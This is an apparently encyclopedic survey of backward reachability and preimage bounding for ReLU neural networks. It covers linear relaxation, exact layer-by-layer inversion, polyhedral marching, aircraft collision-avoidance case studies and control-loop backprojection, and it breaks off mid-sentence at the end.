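# Backward reachability and preimage over-approximation for neural networks

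## What a preimage is and why it is harder to bound than an image

Backward reachability analysis works out which starting points of a system lead to a given outcome. For a neural network, the outcome is a set of outputs, and the starting points are the inputs that the network maps into that set, which are called the set's preimage. The analysis is part of formal verification, the branch of computer science that proves statements about every input in a region, whereas testing checks only some of them. Engineers want such proofs for networks that control aircraft, cars and robots, because a single untested input can cause a collision. If the outputs are dangerous, a set that provably contains their preimage contains every input that leads to them.

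Most verification research fixes a set of inputs and bounds the image, the set of outputs that the network can produce from them. *Provably Bounding Neural Network Preimages* (Kotha, Brix and colleagues, 2023) compares this with the inverse problem, using the example of a controlled vehicle and an obstacle. A forward analysis starts from a region of states and bounds where the controller can take the vehicle next. The inverse analysis starts from the obstacle and looks for the states that lead into it one step later.

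### Networks, polytopes and preimages

Most of the methods concern ReLU networks. ReLU, short for rectified linear unit, is the function $\max(0,z)$. Each layer multiplies the vector it receives by a weight matrix, adds a bias vector and replaces every negative entry by zero:

$$z^{(i)} = W^{(i)}\hat z^{(i-1)} + b^{(i)}, \qquad \hat z^{(i)} = \max(0, z^{(i)}), \qquad \hat z^{(0)} = x.$$

The last layer leaves out the $\max$. A neuron is active when the value entering it is positive and inactive when negative. Once the state of every neuron is fixed, the network is a linear function of $x$ plus a constant, so a ReLU network is piecewise linear.

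Linear inequalities also describe the sets of inputs and outputs. One inequality cuts out a half-space, finitely many together cut out a polyhedron, and a bounded polyhedron is a polytope. The simplest polytope is a box, with a lower and an upper limit on each coordinate. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *PREMAP*, take a box $C$ of inputs and an output set $O$ given by inequalities $c_j^\top y + d_j \ge 0$ for $j=1,\dots,K$, and define the preimage restricted to $C$ as

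$$f_C^{-1}(O) = \{x \in C : f(x) \in O\}.$$

Their running example is a network with two hidden layers of ten ReLUs. It takes a position in a 2 × 2 square and scores four parking lots, one in each quadrant. If $O$ is the set of outputs in which lot 1 scores highest, the preimage is the part of the square that the network assigns to lot 1.

Nobody can compute the exact preimage of a large network, so the practical aim is to bound it from outside or inside. An over-approximation is a set proven to contain the whole preimage, though it may also include other inputs. An under-approximation is a set proven to lie inside the preimage, but it may miss part of it.

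Whether to use an over-approximation or an under-approximation depends on what one wants to prove. If all of the vehicle's starting states lie outside an over-approximation of the unsafe preimage, none of them leads to the obstacle. As Rober, Katz and colleagues (2022) point out in *Backward Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops*, an under-approximation would be useless here because it could miss a dangerous state. For reaching a goal, *Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops* (2021) uses under-approximations, since every starting state inside one is certain to reach the target. The two kinds of approximation are also related, because removing an over-approximation of the unsafe preimage from $C$ leaves an under-approximation of the safe inputs.

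### Linear relaxation

Nearly all the scalable methods rest on one device, which replaces each ReLU by two straight lines. Suppose that, as $x$ ranges over $C$, the value $z$ entering some neuron stays between $l$ and $u$. These limits are the neuron's intermediate bounds. If $l \ge 0$ the ReLU is just $z$, and if $u \le 0$ it is just $0$. A neuron with $l < 0 < u$ is unstable, and for it

$$\alpha z \;\le\; \max(0,z) \;\le\; \frac{u(z-l)}{u-l}, \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1.$$

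The upper line joins $(l,0)$ and $(u,u)$, and it lies on or above the ReLU between those points because the ReLU is convex. The lower line passes through the origin and stays on or below the ReLU for any slope $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, so $\alpha$ can be chosen freely in that range for each neuron.

Substitution then turns these lines into a bound on the whole network. Start with the quantity of interest, $g_j(x) = c_j^\top f(x) + d_j$, which *Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification* (2025) treats as one extra linear layer at the end of the network. This quantity is linear in the outputs of the last hidden layer. To get an upper bound, replace each of those outputs by its upper line if its coefficient is positive and by its lower line if its coefficient is negative. Now the expression is linear in the values entering that layer, and the equation $z = W\hat z + b$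 rewrites it in terms of the outputs of the layer before. Repeat until only $x$ is left. Swapping the roles of the two lines gives a lower bound, and the outcome is a pair of linear functions with

$$\underline a_j^\top x + \underline b_j \;\le\; g_j(x) \;\le\; \overline a_j^\top x + \overline b_j \qquad \text{for all } x \in C.$$

If $f(x)$ lies in $O$, every $g_j(x)$ is at least zero, so every upper bound on $g_j(x)$ is also at least zero. The inputs in $C$ whose upper bounds are all non-negative therefore form a polytope that contains the preimage. Similarly, the inputs in $C$ whose lower bounds are all non-negative form a polytope inside the preimage.

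In one pass through the small parking network, Zhang and colleagues obtain three upper bounds. The inequalities $-12.23x_1 - x_2 + 15.18 \ge 0$, $-0.01x_1 - x_2 + 1.18 \ge 0$ and $-1.06x_1 - x_2 + 2.24 \ge 0$ define an initial region with area about 1.39. The true region for lot 1 is the unit square, with area 1.

The word "backward" can be misleading here, because the substitution runs from output to input but is used to answer a forward question: given that $x$ lies in $C$, how large or small can $g_j(x)$ be? The intermediate bounds come from $C$ alone, and no step of the calculation uses the restriction to inputs whose outputs lie in $O$. The method grew out of robustness certification, which naturally asks the forward question. *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (2018), which presented the framework under the name CROWN, bounds a network's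 outputs when the input moves within a small ball around a given data point. Control engineers also use "backward" in a third sense, backward in time, and *Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops* combines backward-in-time analysis with CROWN's forward bounds.

### A network with two neurons

A very small network shows how far apart the two problems can be. Take

$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x) \quad \text{on } C = [-2,2],$$

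which is simply $|x|$. The values entering the two neurons are $x$ and $-x$. Both range over $[-2,2]$, so both neurons are unstable with $l=-2$ and $u=2$. Their upper lines are $x/2+1$ and $-x/2+1$. In the sum the $x$ cancels and the upper bound on $f$ is the constant 2. The lower lines are $\alpha_1 x$ and $-\alpha_2 x$, which add up to $(\alpha_1-\alpha_2)x$, and with equal slopes the lower bound is 0. The relaxation gives the image as $[0,2]$, which is exactly right.

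The exact preimage of $y \ge 1$ is $[-2,-1]\cup[1,2]$, with total length 2. The over-approximation consists of all $x$ whose upper bound is at least 1. Since the upper bound is 2 everywhere, no input is ruled out and the over-approximation is the whole domain, with length 4, even though the same calculation gave the exact image. The usual measure of quality is the volume ratio, which is the volume of the approximation (here, its length) divided by that of the exact preimage. The ratio here is 2, and a perfect ratio is 1.

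A tighter relaxation would not have helped. A polytope is convex, so any single polytope that contains both $-2$ and $2$ must also contain the full interval between them. Splitting the domain at 0 fixes this, because both neurons are then stable on each side and the bounds become exact.

By contrast, the preimage of $y \le 1$ is the convex set $[-1,1]$, and its over-approximation depends on the lower bound, keeping the inputs with $(\alpha_1-\alpha_2)x \le 1$. Equal slopes, the best choice for the image, reduce this condition to $0 \le 1$, which every input satisfies. The slopes $\alpha_1=1,\ \alpha_2=0$ give $x \le 1$, and swapping them gives $x \ge -1$. Both inequalities are valid, so they can be combined, which gives exactly $[-1,1]$. Good slopes for an image can be the worst ones for a preimage, which is why preimage methods choose them again.

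Inner approximations are no better. For $y \ge 1$, using the slopes $\alpha_1=1,\ \alpha_2=0$ certifies $[1,2]$, which is half of the preimage. For $y \le 1$, the certified set is empty because the upper bound of 2 is greater than 1.

### Where the difficulty comes from

Pulling the output set back through the network one layer at a time fails because the layers do not have inverses. ReLU outputs 0 for every $z \le 0$, so pulling an output of 0 back through a single ReLU already gives an unbounded set, as Rober and colleagues note. Replacing ReLU with a function that is never flat, such as leaky ReLU, solves only part of the problem, because the weight matrices may be singular or may map many dimensions to few.

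Forets and Schilling (2023), in *The inverse problem for neural networks*, work through a case in two dimensions that amounts to

$$y = 2 - 0.46\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1) + 0.32\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2).$$

The preimage of the short interval $2 \le y \le 3$ has three unbounded parts: the quadrant where both coordinates are negative or zero, the strip $x_1 \le 0,\ 0 \le x_2 \le 3.125$, and a diagonal band through the positive quadrant.

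Some ReLU layers never map two different inputs to the same output. Under a criterion by Puthawala and colleagues, a layer has this property when the weight rows of its active neurons have rank equal to the input dimension in every region where the pattern of active neurons stays fixed. The hidden layer of a network that computes $|x|$ meets the criterion because one of $x$ and $-x$ is always active away from zero, and the sign is lost only in the final sum. *Complexity of Deciding Injectivity and Surjectivity of ReLU Neural Networks* (Froese, Grillo and Skutella, 2024) starts from this criterion and proves that deciding whether even one layer meets it is coNP-complete, so there is no fast general algorithm unless P = NP.

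Restricting the preimage to a bounded region $C$ keeps its size finite and, in control problems, also excludes unrealistic states. The obstacle alone does not determine which earlier states are realistic. Rober and colleagues give the example of a vehicle at very high speed, which could reach the obstacle from far away although it would never move that fast in practice. Unless the engineer supplies the operating region, the set of dangerous positions includes these distant ones and becomes needlessly large.

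An exact preimage can consist of a very large number of polytopes. Each pattern of active and inactive neurons can contribute its own, so a network with $k$ layers of $n$ ReLUs may have on the order of $2^{kn}$ of them. Forets and Schilling give the same growth for the image. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) verified aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 ReLUs each, which allows up to $2^{300}$ patterns, or about $10^{90}$. The number is much smaller when the input is low-dimensional. For a single layer of $m$ neurons with $d$ inputs, the number of regions grows no faster than $m^d$, which is polynomial in $m$ when $d$ is small and fixed.

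A preimage computation also has to start from the entire input domain, because the dangerous inputs could be anywhere in it. A robustness check starts from a tiny region around one image or sensor reading, where many neurons are stable and the rest have narrow bounds. Kotha and colleagues call the bounds computed over the entire domain "almost vacuous". They are so loose because the upper line's error grows with the width of a neuron's bounds. At $z=0$ the line lies $-ul/(u-l)$ above the ReLU, which is $u/2$ when $l=-u$. The largest error is therefore 0.05 for bounds of ±0.1 and 1 for bounds of ±2. These errors widen the bounds of the next layer, which makes its lines looser still. Knowledge of the output set could narrow the bounds, but standard forward propagation cannot use it.

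A robustness check depends only on the worst point in the region. If the minimum of some function stays positive, the property holds, even if the bound is loose elsewhere. For a preimage, Zhang and colleagues instead minimise the difference in volume between the approximation and the exact set, so looseness anywhere makes the approximation worse.

Small errors in a bound add much more volume in high dimensions. A box whose sides are all 10 per cent too long has 1.21 times the volume of the tight box in two dimensions and 1.77 times in six. In 784 dimensions, the number of pixels in a 28 × 28 image, the ratio is about $3 \times 10^{32}$. Brute-force refinement is also impractical at this scale, since halving every side of a $d$-dimensional box produces $2^d$ smaller boxes. Computing the exact volume is #P-hard, so researchers generally estimate volumes by sampling when they compare methods.

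### Is it really harder?

In one respect, a preimage is no harder to work with than an image. Checking whether the unsafe preimage within $C$ is empty is the ordinary verification problem of checking whether the network can produce an unsafe output from an input in $C$.

Katz and colleagues stated in 2017 that verifying even simple properties of a ReLU network is NP-complete. This means that a yes answer has a short proof that can be checked quickly, but no known algorithm finds such proofs quickly in every case. In *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, Sälzer and Lange (2022) agreed with the claim but found gaps in the proof. The original argument relies on guessing an input and running the network on it, but it doesn't show that a suitable input exists with few enough digits to write down in reasonable time. Sälzer and Lange instead guess which neurons are active, which leaves a linear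 program that can be solved in polynomial time. They also repaired the other half of the proof, which encodes logical formulas as networks but did not correctly handle real numbers that represent neither true nor false.

The question is hard even for small networks. Sälzer and Lange show that it stays NP-hard with one hidden layer and one output, though it can be answered in polynomial time if the number of ReLUs has a fixed limit. Froese and colleagues prove hardness for two-layer networks with a single output over every input region that contains an open set, however small or simple the region. The hardness therefore comes from the ReLUs and not from an unusual choice of $C$. These are worst-case results, and Katz and colleagues found that the search can leave out many ReLUs in practice.

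Repeated emptiness checks can bound the preimage. To find how far it extends in some direction $c$, one can check whether any input satisfies both $c^\top x \le t$ and the output constraint, and search for the smallest $t$ for which one does. Two directions per coordinate give the tightest box around the preimage, and more directions give a polytope closer to its convex hull. Each check is a standard verification problem, though it may take exponential time. Bounding a preimage this way therefore seems about as hard as verification, but with more work because it requires many checks over a larger region.

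The preimage is much harder to bound than the image when its convex hull describes it poorly. If a network has a single output, its image over a box is an interval, since the network is continuous, and two numbers describe it completely. The preimage has no comparably simple description in general, as the absolute-value network from above shows. Let $t(x) = 1 - |2x-1|$ on $[0,1]$, which rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0, and apply it $k$ times. The result is a ReLU network with two neurons per layer whose image is $[0,1]$ for every $k$.

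The inputs with output at least $1/2$ always have total length $1/2$, but they lie in $2^{k-1}$ separate intervals. For $k=2$ these are $[1/8,3/8]$ and $[5/8,7/8]$. With $k=20$ the network has 40 neurons and the preimage has 524,288 intervals. A single input such as $x = 2^{-20}$, whose output is 1, shows that this preimage is not empty. The smallest single interval containing the preimage covers nearly all of $[0,1]$, so its volume ratio is almost 2.

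## Exact preimages and the first approximations, from the 1990s on

The preimage problem is older than ReLU networks. Researchers in robotics, control and parameter estimation call it set inversion and usually solve it with interval constraint propagation. They keep a lower and an upper limit for every quantity in a calculation and use each equation to tighten the limits on its quantities. According to Forets and Schilling, Sebastian Thrun applied this idea to neural networks in the 1990s. His method, validity-interval analysis, is part of rule extraction, the attempt to describe a trained network with if-then rules.

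### Intervals passed back and forth

Every neuron gets an interval. A forward pass computes it from the intervals of the layer before, and a backward pass starts from limits on the output and works out what they imply for earlier layers. Suppose the value $z=\sum_i w_i h_i + b$ must not exceed $u$. Then each term on the right obeys

$$w_j h_j \;\le\; u - b - \sum_{i\ne j}\min(w_i h_i),$$

where each minimum comes from the current interval of $h_i$. A lower limit works the same way, with maxima. The next step back is from a neuron's output to the value entering it. This is easy for the sigmoid $1/(1+e^{-z})$, the common activation function of the time, because it always increases: an output between 0.5 and 0.9 means an incoming value between 0 and about 2.2. The two passes alternate until the intervals stop shrinking.

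The absolute-value network $y = h_1 + h_2$, with $h_1=\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ and $h_2=\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$ on $[-2,2]$, shows how forward bounds and an output constraint together restrict the input. The forward pass puts both hidden outputs in $[0,2]$ and hence $y$ in $[0,4]$. If $y\le 1$, then $h_1\le 1$ and $h_2\le 1$, because neither is negative. So $x\le 1$ and $-x\le 1$, which gives the exact preimage $[-1,1]$. If $y\ge 3$, each hidden output must be at least 1, because the other is at most 2. This requires both $x\ge 1$ and $x\le -1$, which is impossible. No input therefore gives an output of 3 or more, although the forward pass alone allowed values up to 4.

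A contradiction can therefore prove a rule such as "no input in this box produces that class". If no contradiction is found, the remaining box still contains the whole preimage, but the preimage may be much smaller or even empty. For $y\ge 1$, the box stays at $[-2,2]$, twice the length of the true set.

Boxes also cannot express how two quantities depend on each other. For example, the constraint $|x_1+x_2|+|x_1-x_2|\le 0.1$ on the square $[-1,1]^2$ requires both $x_1+x_2$ and $x_1-x_2$ to lie within 0.1 of zero, which together confine $x_1$ and $x_2$ to the range ±0.1. Interval propagation that handles one equation at a time cannot narrow either variable's range, because as long as $x_2$ can be anything in $[-1,1]$, so can $x_1$, and vice versa.

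Frédéric Maire's later algorithm uses unions of polyhedra, which can represent both inequalities at once. He replaced the sigmoid with a piecewise-linear approximation, so the result was generally approximate. Breutel and Maire added another approximation to make the algorithm scale. According to Forets and Schilling, this early work assumed bounded inputs, bounded activations or activation functions that take every value, which excluded ReLU. They add that recent researchers in backward reachability seem unaware of this work.

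### Inverting a network layer by layer

For piecewise-linear networks, no approximation is necessary. Although a layer without an inverse cannot be undone point by point, one can still pull a set of inequalities back through it. Forets and Schilling's exact algorithm starts from an output polyhedron $\{y: Cy\le d\}$ and alternates between two operations, working from the last layer to the first.

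To pull the set back through an affine layer $y=Wx+b$, substitute:

$$\{x : C(Wx+b)\le d\} \;=\; \{x : CWx \le d - Cb\}.$$

The result is again a single polyhedron, and $W$ may be singular or have any shape, since nobody inverts it.

To pull a set $\{h: Ch\le d\}$ back through a ReLU layer with $n$ neurons, go through the sign patterns $s\in\{0,1\}^n$, where 1 means active. Within one pattern the ReLU only multiplies by the diagonal matrix $D_s$ that has $s$ on its diagonal, so

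$$\mathrm{ReLU}^{-1}(\{h: Ch\le d\}) = \bigcup_{s}\{z : CD_s z\le d,\;\; D_s z\ge 0,\;\; (I-D_s)z\le 0\}.$$

The last two groups of inequalities restrict $z$ to the region where the pattern applies. If the incoming set is a union, each member goes through the same operations separately, because the preimage of a union is the union of the preimages.

For example, in the two-neuron network from the first section, $y=2-0.46\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1)+0.32\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)$, the affine step turns the target $2\le y\le 3$ into the band $0\le -0.46h_1+0.32h_2\le 1$. The ReLU step then has four cases.

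| Signs | What the band becomes | Piece of the preimage |
|---|---|---|
| $x_1>0,\ x_2>0$ | $0\le -0.46x_1+0.32x_2\le 1$ | the diagonal band in this quadrant |
| $x_1\le 0,\ x_2>0$ | $0\le 0.32x_2\le 1$ | a strip up to $x_2=3.125$ |
| $x_1>0,\ x_2\le 0$ | $0\le -0.46x_1\le 1$ | empty, since $x_1$ is positive |
| $x_1\le 0,\ x_2\le 0$ | $0\le 0\le 1$ | the whole quadrant |

When both neurons are inactive, the layer outputs the origin for every input in the quadrant. Forets and Schilling therefore only test whether the origin lies in the target set, and keep or discard the whole quadrant accordingly. This avoids many redundant inequalities.

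Suppose another layer of two ReLUs comes before this one. Each of the three non-empty pieces goes back through that layer's affine map and splits into up to four pieces, so there are 12 cases to examine. A third layer could bring the number to 48. A linear program can check whether a piece is empty, and dropping empty pieces early avoids splitting them further. In the worst case, though, the count still grows exponentially with the number of neurons.

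### An aircraft collision avoidance system

*Exact Preimages of Neural Network Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Matoba and Fleuret, 2020) applies this algorithm to a network that advises a pilot how to turn when another aircraft approaches. The small network replaces a large table that engineers computed by dynamic programming, which certified avionics hardware cannot evaluate directly. The inputs are the horizontal position $(x,y)$ of the other aircraft and its angle of approach $\psi$. The output is one of five advisories: clear of conflict, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right.

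*Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian and Kochenderfer, 2019) checks safety over a whole encounter by dividing the state space into cells. For each cell that the aircraft might have reached, a verification tool determines which advisories the network could give there. A worst-case model of both aircraft then gives the cells they could reach next, and the procedure repeats until it adds no new cells or reaches a near-collision. Julian and Kochenderfer used this method to prove that networks for horizontal and for vertical manoeuvres were safe under certain bounds on how the aircraft move. With looser bounds, they found potentially unsafe encounters.

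The analysis treats a cell that straddles the border between two advisories as giving both, though each state in it gets only one. Matoba and Fleuret estimated that with 40 divisions per dimension, at least 5.1 per cent of the cells straddle a border. With 200 divisions the share is still 1.0 per cent, although the number of cells has risen from 64,000 to 8 million. The error compounds because each state that the analysis wrongly counts as reachable leads to more such states at the next step.

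Their alternative is to compute the preimage $\Xi_i$ of each advisory $i$ once, and then to find the reachable states step by step as

$$R_t = R_{t-1}\,\cup\,\bigcup_{i=1}^{5}\Psi(i,\ \Xi_i\cap R_{t-1}),$$

where $\Psi$ gives the states that can follow under advisory $i$. The borders between advisories are then exact, and any remaining caution comes from $\Psi$ itself. An encounter takes around 40 steps, each of which needs only intersections and the motion model. The expensive part is the five preimages, against a separate set of verifications for every reachable cell.

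Matoba and Fleuret conjecture that computing a preimage takes about as much work as one verification. That seems optimistic, because a verifier can stop at the first unsafe input, whereas a preimage computation has to list every piece. The repeated tent map from the first section has 524,288 pieces with only 40 neurons. Matoba and Fleuret computed a map of the five preimages for one fixed angle of approach, with a network of 16 hidden neurons, but they report no run times and no run of the full safety check.

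Matoba and Fleuret got the network that small by training it to pick the best advisory directly and by using the left-right symmetry of the problem. Julian and Kochenderfer's network, which learned a numerical value for each advisory, had five layers of 25 neurons and chose the correct advisory 97 to 98 per cent of the time. Matoba and Fleuret exceeded 97 per cent with a single layer of 24 neurons, and their 16-neuron version reached about 96 per cent. They considered the small loss acceptable because a highly accurate network can still behave strangely. One such network in the earlier study had islands of "strong right" inside a region of "weak right", so a pilot could hear the advice soften and then harden again as the danger receded. An exact preimage includes even the islands that a plot of sampled points can miss because they are smaller than the grid spacing.

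### What exactness costs

Zhang and colleagues later timed exact preimage generation, for which they cite Matoba and Fleuret, on two small tasks. For the parking network, with its 20 hidden neurons, an exact preimage had 13 polytopes on average and took about 3,175 seconds. The second task used a vertical collision avoidance system with nine networks. According to *Provable Preimage Under-Approximation for Neural Networks* (2023), each network has one hidden layer of 21 neurons and four inputs, one of which, the intruder's climb rate, is fixed. Exact preimages for this system averaged 131 polytopes and took about 6,363 seconds, whereas the method in *Provable Preimage Under-Approximation for Neural Networks (Full Version)* (2023) took under 20 seconds to produce an approximation with 12 polytopes.

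Twenty neurons have 1,048,576 sign patterns, and 21 have twice as many. Both running times work out to about 3.03 milliseconds per pattern, which suggests that the program tried all of them. At that rate, a network with 40 hidden neurons would take about a century.

Nearly all of that effort goes into patterns that no input produces. In the aircraft networks, each of the 21 neurons switches on or off across a plane in the space of the three inputs that vary. Since 21 planes cut three-dimensional space into at most $1+21+210+1330=1562$ pieces, fewer than one in a thousand of the $2^{21}$ patterns can occur.

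### Walking from one linear region to the next

*Reachable Polyhedral Marching (RPM)* (Vincent and Schwager, 2020) avoids this waste by visiting only the regions that exist. It starts from any input and records which neurons are active. With this pattern fixed, each neuron contributes one linear inequality, and together these describe the region around the starting point. Most of the inequalities are redundant. RPM tests an inequality $a_i^\top x\le b_i$ by using a linear program to maximise $a_i^\top x$ subject to all the others, and removes it if the maximum is at most $b_i$. A quick bounding-box check already identifies about 90 per cent of the redundant inequalities.

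Each remaining inequality defines a face of the region, with a neighbouring region on the other side. The algorithm crosses a face by flipping the neuron whose inequality defines it. Flipping a neuron in an early layer can also affect later neurons. A later neuron may have received exactly zero throughout the old region because everything feeding it was off, but may receive a varying signal in the new one. Vincent and Schwager therefore recompute the affected neurons layer by layer, which takes one logical check per neuron and stays fast for networks with tens of thousands of neurons. The algorithm adds unvisited neighbours to a queue and stops when the queue is empty.

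Computing the preimage then takes little extra work. If the network equals $Gx+e$ on a region $P$, the part of the preimage in that region is the polyhedron $\{x\in P : C(Gx+e)\le d\}$, and the full preimage is the union of these polyhedra over all regions. A ReLU network applied repeatedly is itself a deeper ReLU network, so the same method works over multiple time steps. On a learned model of a pendulum, Vincent and Schwager computed the forward and backward reachable sets over 50 steps in 87 seconds on a laptop.

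The march's partial results are also usable, since a search for unsafe inputs can stop at the first unsafe region. In tests on the ACAS Xu aircraft networks, this made it many times faster at finding unsafe inputs than the fastest exact method then available. To prove that no unsafe input exists, the march must visit every region, which took about twice as long as the other method.

How well this approach scales depends on the number of regions. Vincent and Schwager (2022), in a longer paper also called *Reachable Polyhedral Marching (RPM)*, show a random network that has 166 regions and the same number of inputs and hidden neurons as the parking network. They quote a rule of thumb of $N^d$ regions for $N$ neurons and $d$ inputs, which gives $20^2=400$ here. Small control problems with few inputs are therefore tractable, but 200 neurons with eight inputs would give about $2.6\times 10^{18}$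 regions. For networks of a few hundred neurons, they put the count at $10^5$ to $10^6$ within a specified input set, and they know of no accurate way to predict it without enumerating the regions. Their largest example, an image-based system for taxiing an aircraft along a runway, has about 100,000 regions.

A search can also take a shortcut if the network is a homeomorphism, meaning that it is continuous and has a continuous inverse. The preimage of a connected set is then connected, so a search that starts from one region inside the preimage can cover the rest without leaving it. Vincent and Schwager were surprised to find that several ordinarily trained networks are homeomorphisms, including the closed-loop taxiing system. On a learned model of an oscillator, the shortcut made the computation 16 times faster. If the network is not a homeomorphism, the shortcut can miss part of the preimage.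 For the absolute-value network, a search that starts in $[1,2]$ and stays inside the preimage never reaches $[-2,-1]$.

### Summarising a layer with an interpolant

Dathathri, Gao and Murray (2019), in *Inverse Abstraction of Neural Networks Using Symbolic Interpolation*, over-approximated preimages by replacing the growing union at each layer with a simpler set. Vincent and Schwager (2020) wrote that exact methods can compute backward reachable sets and over-approximating ones cannot, but the 2019 work was already a counterexample.

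In logic, an interpolant for two conditions $A$ and $B$ that cannot both hold is a condition $I$ that follows from $A$, contradicts $B$ and contains only variables that $A$ and $B$ share. For example, if $A$ is $x\ge 1$ and $B$ is $x=0$, then $x\ge 0.5$ is an interpolant. The interpolant over-approximates $A$ because it follows from $A$, and it cannot be arbitrarily loose because it contradicts $B$.

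Dathathri and colleagues first run a sample of inputs through the network and keep those whose outputs lie outside the target set $S$. Then they work backwards from the last layer, where the over-approximation $O_{n+1}$ is $S$ itself. At layer $r$, with function $g_r$, they set

$$A_r:\; g_r(p)\in O_{r+1}, \qquad\qquad B_r:\; p \text{ is the value of a sampled input on entering layer } r,$$

and take the interpolant of the two as $O_r$. The two conditions always conflict, because $O_{r+1}$ already excludes the values that the samples have one layer later. The final set $O_1$ therefore contains the entire preimage and none of the samples. For an under-approximation one applies the same procedure to the outputs outside $S$ and takes the complement.

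The interpolants are unions of polyhedra. To build one, the algorithm gathers small polytopes on which $A_r$ holds and others on which $B_r$ holds, and separates the two groups with hyperplanes. It then checks that everything satisfying $A_r$ lies inside the candidate. It turns any exception into a new polytope and repeats the separation.

That check is a verification problem for one layer, and it can still take exponential time because a layer with $n$ ReLUs has up to $2^n$ sign patterns to go through. The method does avoid multiplying the numbers of patterns across layers. A network with four layers of 16 neurons has up to $2^{64}$ patterns, but a check on one of its layers involves at most 65,536. Consistent with this, Dathathri and colleagues found that run time grew exponentially with the width of the layers and almost linearly with their number, in tests on networks with two to four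 hidden layers of 5 to 20 neurons each.

On a network with two layers of ten neurons that sorts points into quadrants, the over-approximation of one quadrant had five polytopes. On a network with four layers of 16 neurons, the inner and outer sets together determined whether the classification was robust for 49 of 50 test points.

They also studied a controller that balances a pole on a moving cart by pushing left or right. For each action, computing the over-approximation took under five minutes and produced a union of just two half-spaces. A new controller that pushes left exactly when the state lies in the set for "left" still got a perfect score of 200. This is limited evidence of a tight fit, since the score depends only on the states the cart visits while it balances. The formal results don't rely on tightness. They proved that if position, velocity, angle and angular velocity all start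 within 0.1 of zero, the next angular velocity stays within 0.5. When they lowered the limit to 0.3 and used the under-approximations, the solver found a starting state that leads to 0.31. This counterexample is genuine because the network is certain to take a given action everywhere inside that action's under-approximation.

The largest example was a monitor for a swimming robot with eight inputs. The monitor must raise an alarm whenever the robot's true state could cause a large torque, given that the sensor reading may be off by up to 0.1 in each coordinate. Checking a reading against the over-approximation took 0.14 seconds on average. If the over-approximation is too large, the monitor gives false alarms, but it never misses a dangerous state within the input region.

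### Changing the network instead

All these methods take the network as given. Hess and Feuerriegel (2026), in *Representation Learning for Exact Preimages*, instead train a predictor whose preimages are simple by design. Their model, TRIO, has the form

$$F(x)=\min_{r=1,\dots,Q}\big[\beta_r+\phi_r(d_r(x))\big],\qquad d_r(x)=\sqrt{(x-c_r)^\top A_r(x-c_r)}.$$

Here $d_r$ measures distance from a learned centre $c_r$, and the positive definite matrix $A_r$ weights some directions more than others. Each $\phi_r$ is a continuous, unbounded, strictly increasing function with $\phi_r(0)=0$, and it can itself be a neural network.

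$F(x)$ is a minimum, so $F(x)\le g$ exactly when at least one of its terms is at most $g$. Since $\phi_r$ is increasing, its term is at most $g$ exactly when $d_r(x)\le\phi_r^{-1}(g-\beta_r)$. This inequality describes an ellipsoid, and $\phi_r$ affects only its radius. Terms with $\beta_r>g$ contribute no inputs. The preimage is therefore a union of at most $Q$ ellipsoids, and computing it for a new threshold only requires inverting one function of one variable per term.

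The absolute-value example fits this form. On $[-2,2]$, $-|x|$ equals the smaller of $-2+|x+2|$ and $-2+|x-2|$, so the centres are $-2$ and $2$. The condition $|x|\ge 1$ is equivalent to $-|x|\le -1$, so both radii are 1. Restricted to the domain, the intervals around the two centres are $[-2,-1]$ and $[1,2]$. Their union is the exact preimage, which no single polytope could represent.

A formula now gives how far a preimage extends in a given direction, which takes a series of NP-hard checks for an ordinary ReLU network. When the inputs range over all of $\mathbb{R}^d$, the smallest value of $a^\top x$ on the preimage is the minimum of $a^\top c_r - R_r\sqrt{a^\top A_r^{-1}a}$ over the ellipsoids, where $R_r$ is the radius. Hess and Feuerriegel report that TRIO solves such optimisation problems much faster than the baselines they compared it with.

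However, the method cannot analyse an existing network, and it handles only one output and one threshold at a time. To find where a particular advisory beats four others, one would have to train the model to predict a single number, such as the largest margin by which another advisory beats it. Hess and Feuerriegel make clear that the preimage is exact only for the learned predictor.

They prove that for any continuous function $f$ on a closed and bounded region and any $\varepsilon>0$, some TRIO model is within $\varepsilon$ of $f$ everywhere, and the model's preimage for every threshold $g$ contains that of $f$ while staying inside the preimage of $f$ for $g+\varepsilon$. Such a model would over-approximate every unsafe set of this kind. But the theorem only guarantees that one exists, and fitting a model to data does not ensure this property. An unsafe input of the true system can therefore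 still lie outside ellipsoids that are exact for the predictor.

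## Backward steps through a control loop using forward tools, 2021 to 2022

In 2021 and 2022, control researchers used CROWN, the forward bounding method from the first section, to compute backward sets. The network that steers a robot has no inverse, but they could start from a bounded region because a machine can only move so far in one step. For example, if a robot's top speed is one metre per second, then one second before it hits an obstacle it is at most a metre away.

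### States that could reach a target and states that do

Control engineers speak of a neural feedback loop when a neural network chooses a system's control input from its current state. With linear dynamics, the loop is

$$x_{t+1} = Ax_t + B\pi(x_t) + c,$$

where $x_t$ is the state at time $t$, $\pi$ is the network, and the engineer knows $A$, $B$ and $c$. The control must lie in a set $\mathcal U$ of admissible values, such as the accelerations a motor can produce, and the state must lie in an operating region $\mathcal X$. Let $\mathcal X_T$ be the target set, which for collision avoidance is the obstacle. Two sets describe where the system may have been one step earlier:

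$$\mathcal R_{-1} = \{x\in\mathcal X : Ax+Bu+c\in\mathcal X_T \text{ for some } u\in\mathcal U\},$$

$$\mathcal P_{-1} = \{x\in\mathcal X : Ax+B\pi(x)+c\in\mathcal X_T\}.$$

The backreachable set $\mathcal R_{-1}$ contains every state from which some admissible control leads into the target. The backprojection set $\mathcal P_{-1}$ contains only the states from which the network's own control leads there, so it is the preimage of the target under the whole loop. Linear inequalities are enough to describe $\mathcal R_{-1}$ because its definition does not involve the network.

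$\mathcal P_{-1}$ lies inside $\mathcal R_{-1}$ as long as the network's output always respects the control limits. If the network can exceed them and the hardware cuts its output off at $\underline u$ and $\overline u$, the analysis has to include the cut-off. *Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops* does this with two extra ReLUs, since

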